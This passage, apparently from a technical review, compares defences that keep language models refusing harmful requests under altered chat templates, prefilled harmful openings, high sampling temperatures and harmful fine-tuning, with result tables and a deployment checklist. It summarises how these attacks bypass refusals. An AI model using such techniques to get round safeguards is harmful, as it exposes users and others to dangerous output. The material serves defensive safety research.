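The strongest argument for changing the weights is that every copy of the model then carries the protection. Most people who run a popular open model will never look at its template, so a fix that relies on them will often fail. On the other hand, many models already refuse reliably in their intended configuration, which is the main reason to fix the deployment instead. Restoring that configuration takes little work and leaves the model's abilities unchanged, whereas no developer can train for every possible error.

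### Training refusals that begin later in a reply

If safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of a reply, an obvious remedy is to extend its effect. Qi and colleagues explain the problem with an extreme case. Suppose training has reduced the probability of a harmful answer's first token, h_1, to zero but has left the rest of the answer as likely as before:

p(h | x) = p(h_1 | x) · p(h_2, …, h_n | x, h_1) = 0 × 1 = 0

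The model never gives the harmful answer on its own, but it completes the answer once something else supplies h_1. In a more robust model, the second factor would also be low, however much of the harmful answer had already appeared.

They built training examples for this from a harmful request, the first k tokens of a harmful answer, and a refusal. Each example reads like an answer that breaks off mid-sentence and turns into "I cannot fulfill your request". They computed the loss only on the refusal's tokens, so the model learns to recover from the harmful opening without learning to produce it. Half the time k was zero, which gives an ordinary refusal, and otherwise it was a random number from 1 to 100.

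Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 of these examples, mixed with harmless instructions and the original model's answers to them. The table gives the share of harmful replies before and after.

| Test | Original model | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Reply starts with 5 harmful tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Reply starts with 40 harmful tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Optimized suffixes, AdvBench | 65.6% | 19.0% |
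| Varied decoding settings, HEx-PHI | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Varied decoding settings, MaliciousInstruct | 84.3% | 1.0% |

The decoding results matter most here because the training did not target decoding settings. Improvement on the prefilled openings is unsurprising, since they resemble the training examples. Sampling can still pick an opening that isn't a refusal, but the retrained model can apparently return to refusing afterwards. Retraining only slightly lowered the win rate of the model's answers against those of an older OpenAI model, from 51.8% to 49.5%.

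However, the experiment tested only one model, and half of the new safety examples were ordinary refusals, so additional safety training of any kind might explain part of the gain. The experiment also didn't change the template, so it shows that a model can still refuse when its reply has been altered, but not whether it can when the prompt has been. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* reports that the training method mentioned earlier improves resistance to prefilled openings.

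Training can also change how well a model performs at high temperatures in general. La Rosa (2026), in *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling*, measured accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam, at temperatures of 0.7 and 1.3. Llama-3.1-8B scored 38 percentage points lower at 1.3. Hermes-3-8B, which was built on the same base model but trained differently afterwards, scored 19 points lower. The test did not measure refusal, but it suggests that developers have some influence over sensitivity to decoding settings. Safety training did not remove this sensitivity in the PreSafe models described earlier, whose attack success rate still rose with temperature.

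### Training on altered templates

A more direct approach is to include the mismatches in the training data. *ChatBug* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a general weakness in which a model trained with one chat template may answer harmful requests when the prompt departs from that template or already contains the start of a reply.

They tested remedies on Vicuna-7B, the most affected of their open models. For adversarial training, they added altered prompts to a set of harmful requests, fine-tuned the model on 60% of the data and tested it on the rest. They compared this with Self-Reminder, the safety prompt described earlier, and SafeDecoding, which lowers the probability of unsafe replies during decoding. The harm figures are percentages of replies without a refusal phrase, and their range covers four kinds of altered prompt. MT-Bench rates conversation quality out of 10.

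| Remedy | Correct template | Altered prompts | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.6% | 52.3–98.5% | 6.28 |
| Self-Reminder | 5.4% | 3.8–78.8% | 6.07 |
| SafeDecoding | 0.2% | 5.0–96.2% | 5.93 |
| Adversarial training, 5 epochs | 1.3% | 1.3–35.3% | 6.15 |
| Adversarial training, 20 epochs | 0.0% | 0.0–5.8% | 6.02 |

Jiang and colleagues consider the drop from 6.28 to 6.02 a significant loss of performance. By their comparison, it takes Vicuna from about the level of Llama-2-70b-chat to below Llama-2-7b-chat. On a ten-point scale it looks more modest, at about 4% of the score. The remedies that left the weights alone cost a similar amount and protected far less, so these results give a deployer no reason to prefer them on grounds of performance. (MT-Bench wouldn't show whether the model had also begun to refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous.)

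A better objection is that the protection may cover only the formats in the training data. Although the test prompts had the same kinds of alteration as the training prompts, after five epochs the model failed to refuse 35.3% of requests in ChatML, compared with 1.3% of requests without control tokens. Lin and colleagues saw a similar limit when Vicuna learned to resist a stray space but not other punctuation.

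Refusals sometimes carry over to another template without special training. Llama-3-8B failed to refuse 1.1% of requests in its own template and 1.3% in ChatML, but 65.4% without control tokens. For a model like this, a developer could leave most foreign templates out of safety training and concentrate on prompts that lack template structure.

### Varying the format during safety training

A more ambitious version would render each training example in a template τ drawn at random from a large set, and minimize the average loss over the draws:

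L = − E_τ [ Σ_t log p(r_t | τ(x), r_1, …, r_(t−1)) ]

Here r is the refusal and τ(x) is the request x rendered with the chat template τ. When the training data use many templates, a model can no longer fit them by refusing only requests that appear between particular markers.

The work on grammatical form is encouraging by analogy, because training on more varied sentences made refusal depend much less on form. Klerings and colleagues also found a feature in the model that represents grammatical form, and amplifying it reliably triggered refusal of harmful requests that weren't commands. The model was evidently able to refuse these requests but needed a familiar form to trigger the refusal. Templates may work the same way, but we can't infer that from an experiment on sentences.

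Among recent studies, *On-Policy Distillation for LLM Safety* (2026) addresses templates most directly. Its method restores refusals that a model has lost through harmful fine-tuning, by distillation on replies the model generates itself. The results of earlier repair methods depended heavily on the template. RESTA, for example, left attack success rates from 6.4% to 66.4% on Qwen2.5. The new method left rates of 6.6% to 11.1% on Qwen2.5, 5.1% to 5.6% on Gemma-2 and 2.1% to 2.4% on Llama-2, whichever template the harmful fine-tuning had used.

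Those low rates apply when the model is deployed in a template labelled SELF, presumably its own. After an attacker tuned the repaired model in the SELF template, its attack success rate rose again when it ran on raw text. So even a training method designed to withstand template changes works best if the deployer uses the right template.

Other work varies the system prompt. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) uses a language model to write diverse safety prompts for its distillation experiments, which might keep refusal from depending on one exact wording. Developers may already do something similar, but outsiders can't easily tell because few developers have shared details of the data they use to train models on system prompts, as *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025) points out.

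To test this remedy decisively, researchers would train a model on many templates, then measure refusal at several temperatures in templates left out of training. No one seems to have published such an experiment, so the evidence for this remedy comes from narrower successes.

### Protecting the first refusal token

A server can also intervene during decoding. In *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability*, Gu, Wang and colleagues (2025) intervene only on the first token of each reply. They collect refusals from the model and count how often each token comes first. In deployment, the server draws the first token of every reply from these frequencies, whatever the request, and decodes the rest normally. For Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, the first token was always "I".

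Fixing the first token as "I" makes a refusal more likely but doesn't guarantee one, because helpful answers can also begin with "I". Suppose, with invented numbers, that a disguised harmful request has a 30% chance of a refusal starting with "I", a 2% chance of a compliant reply starting with "I", and a 68% chance of a compliant reply starting with another token. Fixing the first token raises the chance of refusal from 30% to 0.30/0.32, or 94%. For a harmless request with a 1% chance of refusal and a 15% chance of a helpful reply starting with "I", the chance of refusal rises from 1% to about 6%. Because helpful replies seldom start with "I", the method is effective against harmful requests but also causes some unnecessary refusals.

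Gu and colleagues tested it against eight kinds of jailbreak and counted a jailbreak as successful if the reply contained no refusal phrase. The first two columns give averages calculated from their results, covering seven of the eight kinds for Gemma.

| Model | Jailbreak ASR, normal | Jailbreak ASR, first token fixed | Safe XSTest requests refused, normal | Safe XSTest requests refused, first token fixed | Code tasks solved, normal | Code tasks solved, first token fixed |
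|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 78.5% | 8.0% | 34.0% | 36.0% | 16.5% | 14.6% |
| Llama-2-7B | 11.0% | 1.0% | 41.2% | 42.4% | 14.0% | 12.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.8% | 15.0% | 2.0% | 4.0% | 72.0% | 63.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 39.1% | 14.6% | 12.0% | 20.8% | 58.5% | 51.8% |

On Llama-2, generation took only 2% longer per token. Three of the four models scored exactly the same as before on mathematics problems, but the two stronger models lost seven to nine percentage points on code, even after a program had stripped out the introductory sentence that the forced token produces. Gu and colleagues describe the loss on coding and mathematics as extremely marginal, which is fair for mathematics but too generous for code. An application that needs replies in a strict format, such as JSON, would also have to remove the introductory sentence.

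Howard and colleagues designed their method for high temperatures. It begins a reply with greedy decoding and checks whether the opening is a refusal. If so, the user receives the greedy refusal. If not, the server discards the opening and samples a new reply at the chosen temperature, so ordinary answers stay as varied as before.

In the earlier example where the complying opening has a probability of 2%, greedy decoding refuses, so the user gets a refusal at any temperature. When the probability is 60%, as in the other example, greedy decoding complies, so the check finds nothing and the server samples as usual. A harmless request that the model wrongly refuses under greedy decoding will now always get a refusal.

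Two other methods protect more than the opening of a reply. *Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding* (2025) trains a small model to refuse late in a reply, as Qi and colleagues did, and uses it to steer a larger model during decoding. The two models must share a vocabulary, but the large one needs no retraining. A server could also insert an assistant header partway through a reply, which *Any-Depth Alignment* found reveals whether the model represents the text so far as harmful.

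None of these methods necessarily repairs a faulty template. In the ChatBug tests, SafeDecoding cut failures with ChatML from 52.3% to 5.0%, but the model still failed to refuse 75.4% of requests when the control tokens were missing. The greedy check would also miss a template fault that makes compliance the most likely opening.

### Safety text in the template

A deployer can also change the prompt to make refusals more likely, usually by adding a safety prompt. Software that builds the list of messages may drop or replace that prompt, but text in the template itself appears in every rendered prompt.

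Fogel and colleagues tested this with a template that removes imitation role markers from the user's message and labels the message as untrusted content. They tested seven open models, each from a different family, under four conditions: the template alone, a safety prompt alone, both, and neither. Each model received 100 jailbreak prompts and 100 harmless questions. The table shows the share of jailbreak prompts refused.

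| Model | Neither | Safety prompt | Safety template | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 8B | 29% | 39% | 29% | 46% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 78% | 80% | 84% | 88% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 84% | 87% | 93% | 92% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 46% | 47% | 53% | 58% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 56% | 73% | 70% | 63% |
| Phi 3.1 Mini | 63% | 71% | 73% | 79% |
| Aya-Expanse 8B | 72% | 73% | 84% | 88% |
| Average | 61.1% | 67.1% | 69.4% | 73.4% |

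Fogel and colleagues report that combining the template with the safety prompt raises the average by 12.5%. They must mean percentage points, since the average rises from 61.1% to 73.4%, which is 12.3 points but a relative increase of about 20%. The template alone adds 8.3 points, and the safety prompt alone adds 6.0.

The results vary between models. The template alone had no effect on Mistral, and Llama 3.1 refused less often with both measures than with either one alone. With 100 prompts per model, differences of seven to ten points could be partly chance, but a deployer shouldn't assume that the effects of two safety measures always add up.

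The paper also reports no refusals of harmless questions, although its detailed results show one, from GPT-OSS with both measures. The questions came from SQuAD, a reading comprehension dataset whose typical questions about a passage give a model little reason to refuse. The test therefore rules out indiscriminate refusal but provides little evidence of how the models treat harmless requests that contain alarming words, such as how to kill a computer process.

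*System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026) gives a reason to test such requests. The study compared eight families of system prompt at three levels of clarity. The prompts mainly changed how willing models were to refuse, and had smaller, less consistent effects on how well models told unsafe requests from safe ones. Clearer prompts produced more refusals but did not reliably help models tell the two apart.

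A standard measure separates the two effects. If H is the share of unsafe requests refused, F is the share of safe requests refused, and z converts a share into the matching point on a normal curve, discriminability is

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

A model that refuses 80% of unsafe requests and 10% of safe ones has a d′ of about 2.12. If a safety prompt raises those rates to 90% and 20%, d′ does not change. The model refuses more often but is no better at telling unsafe requests from safe ones. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on the application, and a test with only harmful requests would miss the increase in refusals of safe ones.

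Adding text to a template also creates a mismatch with the training configuration, although a deliberate one. The deployer has to test the new template separately and treat it as the reference from then on.

### How to check a deployment

Checking that a deployed model receives the intended prompt is mostly ordinary software engineering. For someone who can inspect the server, a thorough check has these steps:

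1. Choose one revision of the developer's model files as the reference. Record a hash of the weights, template, tokenizer and decoding file. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from the contents, and in practice any change to a file gives a different one.
2. Use the developer's own code to render a fixed set of conversations, and save the token numbers. Include conversations with and without a system prompt, with several turns, and with every tool and reasoning mode in use.
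3. Send the same conversations through the deployed system and capture the sequence that the model receives. The researchers behind *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* obtained complete prompts by turning on request logging in vLLM. Compare the token numbers, not the text.
4. Hash both sequences. If the hashes differ, find the first token that differs, which often identifies the faulty component.
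5. Let only one component add control tokens. If the template prints the beginning-of-text token, the tokenizer should not add one, and only one program should open the assistant's reply.
6. Fix the date for the comparison, or templates that insert the current date will change the hashes overnight. If the live system needs the real date, let that field vary and nothing else.
7. Set the temperature, cutoffs, order of operations and maximum length explicitly, and record the server version.
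8. Test refusal through the same route that users take, with several replies to each request.

Step 7 is necessary because "default" has no fixed meaning. When La Rosa checked in July 2026, the default temperature was 0.6 in Llama-3.1-8B's file, 0.8 in llama.cpp, and 1.0 in the API documentation of OpenAI and Anthropic. llama.cpp also applies top-p before temperature by default.

Fogel and colleagues have released a program for part of this work. It extracts the templates from two GGUF files, compares their SHA-256 hashes and prints any lines that differ. A company can run it automatically before loading a new model. It would also catch a template that someone had maliciously altered before redistributing the file.

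The program compares the source text of the templates, so it can't replace steps 2 to 4. Two servers can turn the same source into different prompts, as happened with the Qwen template in llama.cpp's version of Jinja. Many companies also customize their templates, and Fogel and colleagues warn that comparing them with the official version would flag every customized template. Comparing with the company's own approved version avoids this.

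A perfect match doesn't prove that the reference is correct, so someone still has to read the rendered prompts. An exact copy of DeepSeek Coder's faulty template would have passed every comparison.

For the refusal test in step 8, both configurations should receive the same requests. Let d_i be the compliance rate for request i in the deployed system minus its rate in the reference configuration. The estimated effect is the average of d_i over n requests, with standard error

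SE = s / √n

where s is the standard deviation of the d_i. Suppose a team sends 300 harmful requests ten times to each configuration and compliance rises from 3.0% to 4.5%. If s is 12 percentage points, the standard error is 0.7 points, and the 95% interval runs from about 0.1 to 2.9 points. Treating the 3,000 replies in each configuration as independent would give a standard error of only 0.5 points, which is too confident because replies to the same request tend to be alike. La Rosa deals with this by keeping all the replies to a question together when resampling the data to estimate uncertainty.

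A second run of the reference shows how many labels change by chance. The test should also include harmless requests and a separate label for broken output, because some judges would count broken output as compliance. In La Rosa's experiment, six of 13 models lost 17 to 38 points of accuracy between temperatures 0.7 and 1.3, mainly because replies ran to the length limit or never stated an answer.

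### Who controls the configuration

Fixes to the deployment and fixes to the weights are both vulnerable to anyone who holds the weights. The usual objection to fixing the deployment is that these people can delete the safety prompt, rewrite the template, raise the temperature or switch off a protective decoding method. But they can also fine-tune the model. In another experiment, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the original Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, and the share of harmful replies rose from 1.5% to 87.9% after six training steps. Their model with deeper refusals held up better under later tuning on harmless data, but it was still vulnerable to tuning on harmful data.

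The objection applies equally to both remedies, because neither can stop a determined person who has the weights. It doesn't settle which remedy is better for everyone else.

| Remedy | Honest deployer | Hosted service | Hostile user with the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training for deeper refusals or varied formats | Helps with errors that nobody has noticed | Helps where customers can change settings | Fine-tuning can remove it |
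| Protecting the first tokens in decoding | Helps if the server program supports it | Works for every request, and customers can't turn it off | The user can switch it off |
| Safety text in the template | Helps until an update overwrites it | Customers can't delete it | The user can delete it |
| Checking prompts and settings | Finds accidental faults and altered files | The provider can check everything | No effect |

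Honest deployers stand to gain the most from both fixes. They want the model to refuse harmful requests and will correct any fault they know about, so checking works well for those with the time and skill to do it. A hobbyist who downloads a converted file probably has neither, and depends on the developer's training and on whoever converted the file. Developers could help by publishing reference token sequences with their models, which would reduce steps 2 to 4 to running a script.

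A hosted service can enforce a configuration because its customers have no access to the weights. In the ChatBug tests, the Claude and Gemini services gave customers no way to alter the chat format. A restriction on templates, prefills or extreme temperatures therefore binds even hostile customers, who could ignore it if they ran the model themselves. It also limits some customers who have good reasons to use a prefill or a high temperature. Training is the better protection for any setting that the service leaves open.

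Services that let customers fine-tune a model are a special case, because customers then affect the weights without holding them. Qi and colleagues propose a training loss that resists changes to the first few tokens of a reply. At each position t, it multiplies the usual training signal by

w_t = 2σ(β_t Δ_t), where Δ_t = log p_original(y_t) − log p_tuned(y_t)

Both probabilities are conditional on the prompt and the earlier tokens, and σ is the function 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The weight is 1 at the start of tuning and shrinks as a token becomes more likely than it was in the original model. A larger β_t makes it shrink faster. β_t is 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. When a token becomes ten times as likely, its weight falls to 0.48 at the first position and 0.02 at the next four, but only to 0.89 later in the reply. The model can still learn a new task, while its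 opening tokens change much less.

After ordinary tuning on harmful examples, Llama-2 gave harmful replies to 88.9% of test requests, compared with 4.6% after tuning with the restricted loss. When the training data were school mathematics problems, the restricted loss lowered Llama-2's accuracy from 41.7% to 37.4% but didn't lower Gemma's. The method changes the weights, but it works only if the service controls the training program, because a hostile user with a downloaded copy would use the ordinary loss.
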